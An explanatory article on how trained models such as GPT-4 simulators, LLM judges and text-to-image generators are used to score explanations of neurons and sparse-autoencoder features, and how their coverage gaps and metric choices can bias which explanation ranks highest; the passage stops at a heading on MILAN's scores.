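# Bias from trained models used to score interpretability explanations

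## How a trained model comes to score an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. A network passes its input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, through many layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Programmers don't choose what these numbers represent. To find out, researchers often pick one small part of the network, collect the inputs on which its activation is high, and describe in a few words what those inputs have in common, such as "dogs" or "legal language". They call this description an explanation.

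Explanations can be wrong, and a person can check them by eye for a handful of neurons but not for a whole network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 both to write and to score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. OpenAI, where they worked, gave safety as a reason for the project, since it hopes eventually to find problems in its largest models by interpreting them. Using one trained model to score explanations of another has since become routine. The scoring model has weaknesses, though, and if it handles some concepts better than others, the highest-scoring explanation may not be the most accurate.

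### What an explanation claims

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input. The simplest unit is a neuron. In an image network the unit is often a channel, which responds to the same pattern at every position in the picture. In language models it is often a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label, and an SAE is an add-on network meant to separate these things. It has one very wide hidden layer, whose neurons are the features, and is trained to reproduce the original activations with only a few features active at a time. One SAE used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) has about 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at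 once.

To label a unit "dogs" is to predict that its activation will be high on inputs that contain dogs and low on inputs that don't. Testing the label requires both kinds of input, because a unit that responds to every animal would also pass a test that used only pictures of dogs.

The prediction concerns only inputs. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes their language model produce words about reputation but follows no simple pattern in the text the model has read. An explanation of that effect needs a different test, and Oikarinen and colleagues leave such "output-based" explanations outside their framework.

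### Two vectors and a formula

Testing the prediction requires a set of inputs, preferably ones that weren't used to write the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues use these inputs to build two lists of equal length. The activation vector, $a_k$, holds the activation of unit $k$ on each input. The concept vector, $c_t$, records whether the concept named in the explanation $t$ is present in each input, using 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability in between. Running the network produces the activation vector, but filling in the concept vector requires a person or a model that can recognise the concept.

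Their framework, NeuronEval, is based on the observation that nearly every published score depends only on these two lists and can be written as $s(a_k, c_t)$. They rewrote the evaluations of 19 seemingly dissimilar earlier studies in this form. Some of the studies asked online workers about photographs, and others had a language model guess activations word by word. The studies differ in the formula they use, the inputs they test on, how finely they divide those inputs (whole images, pixels, words), and where they get $c_t$.

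Three of the formulas treat a unit as simply on or off, so researchers first set a threshold, for instance by counting the top 5% of activations as "on". Write $|a_k|$ for the number of inputs on which the unit is on, $|c_t|$ for the number that show the concept, and $a_k \cdot c_t$ for the number where both hold. Then:

- Recall is the share of activating inputs that show the concept, $a_k \cdot c_t \,/\, |a_k|$.
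- Precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit, $a_k \cdot c_t \,/\, |c_t|$.
- Intersection over union (IoU), a measure of overlap, divides the inputs where both hold by the inputs where at least one does: $a_k \cdot c_t \,/\, (|a_k| + |c_t| - a_k \cdot c_t)$.

Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the concept as a predictor of the unit. This swaps the names of recall and precision but doesn't change the arithmetic.

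Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the formulas with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Their hypothetical unit activates on pets, so $a_k$ is [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. Four candidate explanations score as follows.

| Explanation | Images marked 1 in the concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | all six | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 6 (0.5) | 3 of 6 (0.5) |
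| pet | both dogs and the cat | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) | 3 of 3 (1) |
| dog | both dogs | 2 of 3 (0.67) | 2 of 2 (1) | 2 of 3 (0.67) |
| cat | the cat | 1 of 3 (0.33) | 1 of 1 (1) | 1 of 3 (0.33) |

Recall is perfect for both "animal" and "pet", so anyone who relies on it will miss an explanation that is too broad. Precision has the opposite fault, since it is perfect for "dog" and "cat" although each leaves out part of what the unit does. Of these three metrics, only IoU scores "pet" above all the others. Correlation, another common choice, also ranks "pet" first, with 1, ahead of "dog" at 0.71 and "cat" at 0.45. It is undefined for "animal" because that concept vector is constant.

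Researchers usually show human raters a unit's highest-activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Careful raters could therefore approve an overly broad label such as "animal" without making a mistake.

### Where the concept vector comes from

The table treats the concept vector as given. That is harmless with six pictures of animals, but on a real network, obtaining the vector is most of the work. NeuronEval lists four sources for it.

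One is labelled data. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged several image collections into one set, Broden. People had marked objects, parts, materials and textures in the images, mostly pixel by pixel, and software had added the colour names. The researchers then compared each unit with 1,197 concepts by IoU and kept the best match. They acknowledged that a unit that tracks a sensible concept missing from Broden will score badly, and their check with human raters supports this. In the fifth layer of one network, raters accepted the method's label for 71% of the units that people could interpret. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37%. Raters accepted labels written by people 91% and 82% of the time in the same two layers, so most of the drop from the fifth layer to the first comes from the method. Bau and colleagues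 attribute it to Broden having few low-level concepts.

A fixed list of explanations guarantees that each one has its own test set. Newer methods lose that guarantee because they let a language model phrase the explanation freely. One explanation from Paulo and colleagues begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentions returns, reversals and shifts of position, state or context. Nobody has a collection of texts with those words marked. A label set for "verbs" would be too broad and one for "return" too narrow, and the next feature will need a different set.

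People can read such a description and apply it, but they have to be paid. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the cost of labelling a full image set for one explanation of one unit, with three raters per image, at about $600. They cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing more informative images and combining the ratings better, though the study still covers only a modest number of units. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their language-model pipeline could write explanations for a million features for $200. Writing explanations is cheaper than checking them, but the gap is wide enough to explain why researchers who check at scale use models.

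A model can replace the human rater by predicting the concept vector. It can also generate new inputs. For example, if an image model draws pictures from the word "dog", those pictures count as showing a dog and everything else in the test set counts as not showing one. These labels are incomplete because the ordinary photographs used for comparison may also contain dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues examine this weakness with their missing-labels test.

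### Four kinds of learned evaluator

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output goes into the score. Four kinds are in use.

A generator makes new test inputs, usually from the explanation. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a text-to-image model and bases the score on whether the unit responds more to the generated images than to ordinary photographs.

A simulator uses the explanation to predict how strongly the unit will activate on each word or word fragment of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, as in the work of Bills and colleagues.

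A judge model either decides whether an explanation fits a given input or rates the explanation directly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes two common versions. In "detection", the judge sorts whole passages into activating and non-activating ones. In "fuzzing", it decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones the explanation describes.

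A reconstructor tries to rebuild activations using only a text description of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activations from them. It scores the result by how much of the variation in the original activations the reconstruction recovers.

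The reconstructor doesn't fit the two-vector scheme. It works with a whole layer's activations at one point in a text, whereas the other evaluators work with one unit across many inputs, and it uses no list of concept labels. It still depends on a trained model's competence. If the reconstructor handles a topic poorly, it will produce the wrong activations even from a true description.

A judge's score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) makes this point about stored test data, where the way the examples were cut and marked can reveal the answer. A score on such data is evidence about the explanation only if the judge beats every rule that ignores the explanation.

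### Noise and gaps

All measurements contain errors, and an evaluator that sometimes errs may still be useful, depending on the kind of error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls an error random if it varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and generally takes its average to be zero. It calls an error systematic if it ["remains constant or varies in a predictable manner"](JCGM).

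Collecting more ratings reduces the random error in human labels, though it is expensive. In a crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that online workers mislabelled about 13% of images, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If the workers err independently, a majority vote of three is wrong about 4.6% of the time, and a vote of nine about 0.3%. Rare concepts need the extra votes. Among 10,000 images of which ten show a lizard, a single rater would wrongly label about 1,300 images as lizards, and a panel of nine about 30.

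A coverage gap is a concept that the evaluator draws, recognises or predicts worse than others, so that explanations naming it get the wrong score. In the example of the six animals, a judge model might recognise dogs perfectly but apply the word "pet" only to the first dog, which wears a collar. The concept vector for "pet" then becomes [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0], and its IoU falls from 1 to 0.33. "Dog" still scores 0.67, so it ranks above "pet", the correct answer. Asking the same judge again doesn't change the result, and adding more pictures of the same sort only makes the wrong result look more certain.

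Human raters can have gaps too. If none of nine raters can tell two species of warbler apart, a majority vote won't reliably correct their errors. The danger is greater with a learned evaluator because a single model often scores every explanation in a comparison. For instance, van der Ben and colleagues use Google's Gemini Flash as the only scorer, which is sensible for studying other parts of the procedure but leaves any gap in Gemini Flash in place throughout.

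A gap does not always distort a comparison. If two methods both explain a unit as "pet", their scores drop by the same amount and their ranking does not change. The ranking can be wrong when one method names a concept that the evaluator handles well and the other names one that it handles badly. The JCGM notes in its definition that a known systematic error can be corrected, but measuring the error requires a value to compare against, and freely worded explanations lack one.

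Researchers can respond to this in three ways. They can treat a trained model as a sound measure once it passes checks on concepts that have real examples. They can conclude that gaps remain after such checks and determine which explanation scores higher whenever the evaluator handles one explanation's concept better than a rival's. Or they can trust a score only once it agrees with reference answers, meaning labels or known unit functions from outside the evaluator.

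## The case that a checked model is a sound measure

Researchers who score explanations with a trained model usually begin their case with the limits of the alternatives. Freely worded (open-vocabulary) explanations have no ready-made test sets. Before Kopf and colleagues built CoSy, each new method for explaining image networks came with its own test. The INVERT and CLIP-Dissect papers compared their labels with the class names of a network's final layer, while the FALCON paper used paid online workers to pick the best explanation. Researchers could not compare results from such different tests, so they had no good way to choose between the methods.

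Human ratings remain expensive even when researchers choose the images well. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) aimed for about $2.20 per explanation, with 180 inputs, and accepted an expected error of 20% to 25% in the resulting correlation. At that price, checking a million SAE features would cost $2.2 million. A language model can do it for about $6,000, based on Paulo and colleagues' figures for detection.

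The highest-activating inputs that raters usually see also account for only a small part of a unit's effect. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time. They recorded how its predictions changed on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into 1,000 classes. The 100 photographs with the highest activations accounted for about 1.5% of a channel's total effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. To test an explanation over a unit's whole range, a researcher has to know which of tens of thousands of images show the concept.

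Defenders of learned evaluators therefore propose to test a model where real labels exist and then rely on it where they don't. Oikarinen and Weng call labelled data the ideal case. Where it is missing, they use SigLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Its raw ratings aren't probabilities, so they convert them with the formula

$$P(c \mid x) = \sigma\big(a\,E_T(c)\cdot E_I(x) + ab\big).$$

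$E_T(c)$ and $E_I(x)$ are the lists of numbers that SigLIP produces for the concept $c$ and the image $x$. Their product is larger when the concept fits the image better, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants $a$ and $b$ so that the probabilities matched the known ImageNet labels as closely as possible, after adding broader categories to the class names. They then used the same constants for every other concept. The constants can correct a general tendency to rate concepts too high or too low, but not a weakness on one particular concept. The method therefore assumes that SigLIP is about as good on unlabelled concepts as on ImageNet's.

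Oikarinen and Weng also set conditions for a good simulator. It should accept any concept that someone can put into words, predict roughly what a person would predict, and be a different model from the explainer. If both models misunderstand a concept in the same way, a wrong explanation can get a high score. In their experiments, the simulator and one version of the explainer were different SigLIP models, so they could still have shared some misunderstandings.

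### Testing an explanation with generated images

CoSy (Concept Synthesis) applies this approach to image networks. Kopf and colleagues first gave the explanation to a text-to-image model as a prompt. They mostly used Stable Diffusion XL with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the explanation, and generated 50 images for each explanation. For networks that classify scenes, they found that "photo of" worked better.

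They then run the generated images and a control set of real photographs through the network under study, and record the unit's activation on each image. The control set is usually a balanced selection of validation images from the dataset the network was trained on. For a channel, they average the activation over all positions in the image to get one number per image.

The last step compares the two sets of numbers. Let $A_0$ be the activations on the $n$ control images and $A_1$ the activations on the $m$ generated images. One score is the AUC:

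$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a<b]$ is 1 if the generated image activates the unit more than the control image does, and 0 otherwise. The AUC is therefore the share of all possible pairs in which the generated image comes out ahead. The other score is the mean activation difference (MAD):

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar b-\bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a\in A_0}(a-\bar a)^2}}.$$

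Here $\bar b$ and $\bar a$ are the average activations on the generated and control images. The denominator is the standard deviation of the control activations, so a MAD of 2 means that the generated images activate the unit, on average, two standard deviations more than the control images do.

Suppose four control images produce activations of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and two generated images produce 3 and 6. The generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The average activation is 4.5 for the generated images and 2 for the controls. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the control activations, 2.16, gives a MAD of 1.16. If the second generated image produced 60 instead of 6, the AUC would stay the same and the MAD would rise to 13.7. Kopf and colleagues report both because the AUC is robust to outliers, while the MAD measures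 how strongly the unit responds.

### The checks on CoSy

Kopf and colleagues tested the generator on 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, for which they had real photographs. They tried five prompts with two image models and compared the generated images with the real ones using CLIP, a model similar to SigLIP that turns pictures with similar content into similar lists of numbers. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Stable Diffusion XL with the close-up prompt had the highest average similarity, 0.72.

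That number is hard to interpret on its own. The worst prompt, which asked for "a painting of" the object, still averaged 0.64, and the difference between the two averages is about as large as the typical variation between classes. CLIP is also a trained model and may have its own gaps. The comparison is a reasonable way to choose a prompt, but it is weak evidence that the pictures can stand in for photographs.

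A better check of generated images is to see how image networks respond to them. Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, so its intended function is known. Kopf and colleagues compared how 50 output neurons from four ImageNet classifiers responded to generated and real images of their class. The generated images produced slightly higher activations, but the difference was small compared with its spread across classes. For ResNet18's "coffee mug" neuron, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. This is evidence against the worry that networks react abnormally to synthetic images, at least for these classes. Later researchers have tested this further.

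They then tested whether CoSy could distinguish right labels from wrong ones. They scored each of the 50 output neurons against its true class name and against a randomly chosen one. The averages were as follows.

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
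| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The control set in this test included photographs of the true class. When Kopf and colleagues removed them, the true labels' scores did not change and the random labels averaged 0.49 to 0.52.

The separation is nearly perfect on average, but some individual scores are much lower. For ResNet18, the 50 scores for correct class names average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Because an AUC can't exceed 1, at least one of those scores must be about 0.7 or lower, so at least one correct and fairly ordinary class name did badly. Scores for random labels vary much more, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.23, so a moderately lucky random label also scores about 0.7. A score near 0.7 therefore means little for a single unit, although averages over 50 units are much more reliable.

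The wrong labels were also easy to reject because a random ImageNet class is usually nothing like the true one. For example, a "coffee mug" neuron won't respond much to submarines. Researchers comparing explanation methods often have to choose between similar labels, such as "mug" and "cup", and this test contains few such pairs.

Kopf and colleagues also repeated the image generation for six classes with ten different random seeds, which change the pictures but not the prompt. The AUC averaged 0.998 overall and 0.992 for the lowest-scoring class, "beer bottle". The choice of seed therefore adds very little error, but repeating the generation can't reveal a coverage gap.

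They acknowledge that a text-to-image model may never have seen a concept in training and may struggle with abstract ones such as "white objects". They answer that researchers can often deal with missing concepts by examining the generator's training data and testing its performance. They argue that difficulty with an abstract concept is partly a flaw in the explanation, because explanations should be easy for people to understand. This is fair for explanations so vague that nobody could say what to draw, but "white objects" is clear enough that anyone can sort photographs by whether they show one.

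### Predicting activations from an explanation

Text has an advantage over images for scoring explanations, because the scoring model can read both the explanation and the test passages as text. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this to build the simulator that much later work relies on. They explained GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure Bills and colleagues used. They ran 60,000 random excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the network, each 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation written beside every token. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation.

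To test the explanation, they gave it to GPT-4 again, this time as the simulator, together with excerpts that it hadn't used to write the explanation. The score is the correlation between the simulated and real activations,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat s_i\,\hat a_i,$$

where $\hat s_i$ and $\hat a_i$ are the simulated and real activations on token $i$, after rescaling each list to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated lists give about 0. Because of the rescaling, the simulator only has to predict where the activation rises and falls, and by how much relative to the rest of the text.

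Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, which mixes excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones. This makes the score more informative about when the neuron is active, but strong activations are far more common in the test than in ordinary text.

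Correlation treats an error as equally bad whether or not it affects what the network does. To check this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured the change in GPT-2's output. Atkinson and Feucht write the resulting ablation score as

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,s(x)),\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\mu),\,m(x)\big)\big]}.$$

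Here $m(x)$ is the set of probabilities that GPT-2 normally assigns to the next token of a text $x$. It assigns $m(x,s(x))$ when the neuron takes its simulated activations, and $m(x,\mu)$ when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the constant average. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) calls it critical to use tests that intervene on the network, because a neuron can encode information that the network never uses.

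Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, after finding that it was a reasonable substitute. That finding supports their choice of formula, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is a good simulator, because both formulas use GPT-4's predictions. A concept that GPT-4 can't recognise would tend to lower both scores.

The comparison with human judgments is more independent. The explainer and simulator were both GPT-4 here, which breaks one of Oikarinen and Weng's conditions, and a high-scoring explanation could in principle be a code that only GPT-4 can decode. Bills and colleagues asked human contractors to judge explanations and found that they preferred the higher-scoring ones, so such a code probably doesn't account for most of the good results. But people still did the simulator's job better than any of the models. At the time, the argument for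 using a model was that it was cheaper and faster.

Most explanations failed the simulation test. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had a score of at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the neuron does several unrelated things, or that the simulator can't apply a correct explanation. The last of these does happen, since Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than the smaller Llama 3.1 70b.

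Lee and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that simulation ranks explanation methods as people would. They tested whether GPT-3.5 would write better explanations if the prompt laid out the activations more readably, comparing the original prompt with four new ones. Under simulation, a prompt called Summary had the highest average score, 0.21, and the original had the lowest, 0.17. Five of the researchers also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and they too put Summary first, with 4.31 out of 5, and the original last, with 3.49. The two rankings differed only in the order of third and fourth place. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, neither the simulation scores nor the human ratings showed a significant overall difference between the prompts.

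Researchers use scores to make this kind of comparison, and the simulator passed the test. However, the human ratings covered only neurons whose original explanations had scored above 0.35 in simulation, which left out neurons on which a simulator does badly. The five prompts were also used to explain the same neurons, so a topic that the simulator handled poorly would have lowered the scores of all five.

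### Detection and fuzzing

SAEs made simulation too expensive for routine use. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline. The group developed two cheaper scores, detection and fuzzing, in which a judge answers yes or no instead of predicting numbers.

Paulo and colleagues, who developed the scores, argue that little is lost. An SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere, so most of the information about it is in whether it is on or off. They also think a test should include plenty of text where the feature is off. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but poor precision. A simulator could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation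 if the test texts contain few ordinary uses of the word.

In detection, the judge reads whole passages, five at a time, and decides whether each one fits the explanation. If the explanation concerns the "tight end" position in American football, the judge should accept a passage about the Patriots' tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. EleutherAI first used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random non-activating passages. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each.

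In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked words in a passage fit the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, all 70 passages activate the feature. In 50 of them the marks are on the tokens that activate it, and in the other 20 they are on randomly chosen tokens that don't. With the football explanation, the judge should accept a mark on "tight end" and reject one on "about". Both scores can be read as accuracies, averaged over the two kinds of example, or as AUCs, which van der Ben and colleagues use, and guessing gives 0.5 in either case.

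The same explanation can score very differently under different methods. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on certain uses of "is", with an explanation about verbs that link a subject to further information. The explanation scored 0.90 in fuzzing, since the judge could recognize a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 in detection, because most passages contain linking verbs and the explanation doesn't specify which uses activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

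The researchers validated the fuzzing and detection scores partly by comparing real explanations with random ones. Real explanations had median scores of 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, while random ones had a median of 0.51 on both. The scores also agreed to some extent with simulation. Over 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. EleutherAI had earlier reported a similar comparison as a sanity check, but said it didn't regard simulation as ground truth. Two strong judges, Llama 3.1 70b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave similar distributions of fuzzing and detection scores. Smaller judges gave lower scores, and van der Ben and colleagues later found that choices in the scoring procedure dominate the variance of such results.

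In the most important check, people rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, yet did about as well or better. But raters could not use this scale to mark down an explanation that also fits texts on which the feature is off. The agreement is therefore mainly about recall, while the new scores were meant to improve the measurement of precision.

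The evidence on precision is weaker. EleutherAI's researchers looked at individual cases and found that the fuzzing judge failed badly on passages with wrong marks. They suspected that the task was too hard for it. Detection has a different problem. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random passages are extremely varied and rarely contain the word at issue. A judge can reject nearly all of them with the explanation "the word 'stop'", even though the feature needs "don't" or "won't" before it. They suggest drawing the negative passages from similar features instead.

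### Where the checks stop

Kopf and colleagues conclude that their checks guarantee a reliable evaluation. But all the checks with a known answer used output neurons, and the explanations were class names such as "coffee mug". In their main benchmark, they scored 50 randomly chosen units from a late hidden layer in each of six networks, and nobody knows the right explanation for a hidden unit.

The wording of the explanations also differed. INVERT chose its explanations from the dataset's labels, so the ImageNet checks apply to it fairly directly. CLIP-Dissect could also choose from the 20,000 most common English words, most of which are not names of ImageNet classes. The third method, MILAN, wrote free-form descriptions, and its average scores were mostly close to chance. Kopf and colleagues also scored units in earlier layers of ResNet18, which tend to respond to simpler patterns, and found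 that scores generally decreased towards the early layers. They had not checked how well the generator produces images of such patterns, so the lower scores could come from worse explanations, worse images, or both.

The checks on language-model scores have been more realistic in this respect. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of freely worded explanations for actual SAE features. But a correlation over 81 explanations measures the judge's overall performance. It could be just as high if the judge misread every explanation about chemistry, as long as there were only a few of them.

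## The case that the evaluator's gaps decide the winner

Researchers mostly use these scores to compare explanation methods, and each method words its explanations differently. INVERT picks class names, while MILAN writes phrases such as "white areas". If an image generator draws accurate images from class names but not from phrases like that, MILAN's scores will be too low across units. Scoring more units doesn't remove the error, because MILAN words its explanations the same way for all of them.

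### When the pictures don't show the concept

CoSy's AUC can be read as an average over the generated images, each of which scores the share of control images that it beats. Suppose that a share $q$ of the generated images shows the concept and the rest show something else. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = q\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{concept}} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{other}}.$$

This equation is exact. The mean activation difference (MAD) follows the same rule, because the generated images enter it only through their average activation.

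Suppose a correct explanation would score an AUC of 0.95 if the generator always drew it properly. The generator succeeds only 30% of the time, and the failed images score 0.5, about what random class names scored in the tests by Kopf and colleagues. The observed AUC is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635. A rival explanation is only half right, but the generator draws it properly every time, so it scores 0.80, as it should, and beats the correct explanation.

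The two explanations tie when $0.95q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.80$, which gives $q = 2/3$. So the correct explanation loses whenever the generator fails on more than a third of its images.

The result also depends on what the generator draws when it fails. If the failed images are near misses that score 0.75, the correct explanation gets 0.81 and narrowly wins. A generator that draws a grey wall for "white areas" does less harm than one that draws a parking lot, at least if the unit responds a little to grey.

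The score alone can't show which kind of problem caused it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, the explanation is "animal", and 30% of the generated animals are dogs. The AUC is again 0.635, but this time the explanation deserves a low score because it is too broad. The individual activations would also look alike in both cases, with one group of high values and one of low values. To tell the cases apart, someone has to look at the pictures and judge whether they show what the explanation describes. That is quick for one explanation, but doing it for a whole network brings back much of the human work that the generator was supposed to replace.

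### Why narrow explanations escape a penalty

A second problem would remain even if the image generator were perfect. Generated images show whether the concept activates the unit, but they don't show what else activates it. So for a unit that responds to all pets, "dog" scores about as well as "pet", as it did on precision in the six-animal example.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests for this kind of bias. Both start with a unit whose concept is known and a correct concept vector, a list with a 1 for each input that shows the concept. In the missing-labels test, they change a random half of the 1s to 0, which represents an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add 1s at random until there are twice as many, which represents an explanation that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

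They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often the change lowered the score by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests. This had to hold for real units from eight settings covering image and language models, and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. Only five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

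Neither of CoSy's scores was among them. Oikarinen and colleagues call CoSy's AUC "inverse AUC" because it treats the unit as a detector of the concept. The table shows the share of real units for which each score fell.

| Score | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|
| CoSy's AUC ("inverse AUC") | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
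| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

CoSy's scores are good at detecting explanations that are too broad but poor at detecting ones that are too narrow. Recall is poor at detecting explanations that are too broad.

The reason is that most concepts are rare. Imagine 10,000 photographs, ten of which show a lighthouse, and a unit that is on for exactly those ten. With correct labels, the AUC and the IoU are both 1. The missing-labels test deletes five of the labels. The unit still scores the five labelled lighthouses above 9,990 of the 9,995 other images and ties them with the five unlabelled lighthouses. With each tie counted as half, the AUC is 0.99975. This drop is too small to count, although the labels now miss half of the images the unit is on for. The IoU falls to 0.5.

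The results on real units fit this account. CoSy's AUC fell for all units in a set of bird photographs where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images. It fell for only 21% of the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where a typical class makes up 0.1% of the images.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real subclasses, because a random half of the lighthouses isn't a concept that anyone would propose as an explanation. The subclasses came from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. They used 400 units for broad categories and replaced each category with its largest subclass. CoSy's AUC fell for 54% of the units and the MAD for 52%, which is no better than with random halves. Correlation fell for all 400 units.

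Oikarinen and colleagues explain why keeping the generated images and switching to a better score doesn't work. Control images that show the concept are still labeled as not showing it. Suppose CoSy generates 50 pictures of lighthouses and the control set happens to contain another 50. A perfect lighthouse unit is on for all 100, but only 50 carry the label, so a correct explanation gets an IoU of 0.5. An equally good explanation whose concept is absent from the control set would get an IoU of 1. The AUC avoids this unfairness because it hardly changes when labels are missing, and for the same reason it hardly changes when an explanation is too narrow. Generator-based tests are therefore limited to scores that fail the missing-labels test.

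This problem is separate from coverage gaps, since it doesn't depend on which concepts the generator draws well, but it makes those gaps more harmful. "Pet" gets no credit for covering more of the unit's behaviour than "dog", so it can't make up for even a small disadvantage in how well the generator draws it.

### Possible repairs

Oikarinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should give up generated images. They recommend combining them with a second measurement that detects narrow explanations. Generated images can supply the precision, and the recall can come from real inputs that activate the unit strongly, labelled by people or a model. The F1-score combines the two:

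$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used this approach for language models, with a model supplying the labels for recall. Human labeling costs less for recall than for most other scores, because people need to see only the strongly activating inputs.

The F1-score penalises "dog" for leaving out cats, but it doesn't correct for failed drawings. If the generator draws a perfect explanation correctly 30% of the time, and the failed images don't activate the unit, the explanation has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 1, so its F1-score is 0.46. A rival explanation that covers half of what the unit does, and that the generator always draws correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Its F1-score is 0.67, so it ranks above the perfect explanation.

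Another suggestion is to have a second model label every image, generated and real, instead of using the prompt as the label. This could solve both problems, because the second model would mark the lighthouses in the control set and reject generated images that don't show the concept. But the result would then depend on which concepts the second model fails to recognise. Recognising white areas is probably easier than generating them on request, so this is the most promising repair for labels of that kind.

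Oikarinen and colleagues also tried combining CoSy's AUC with the ordinary AUC, as the F1-score combines precision and recall. The combined score passed both tests on simulated units. On real units, removing labels lowered the score for 96% of units in one network and 89% in another, just short of the 90% mark. The ordinary AUC needs concept labels for real images, which a generator doesn't provide.

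### MILAN's low scores

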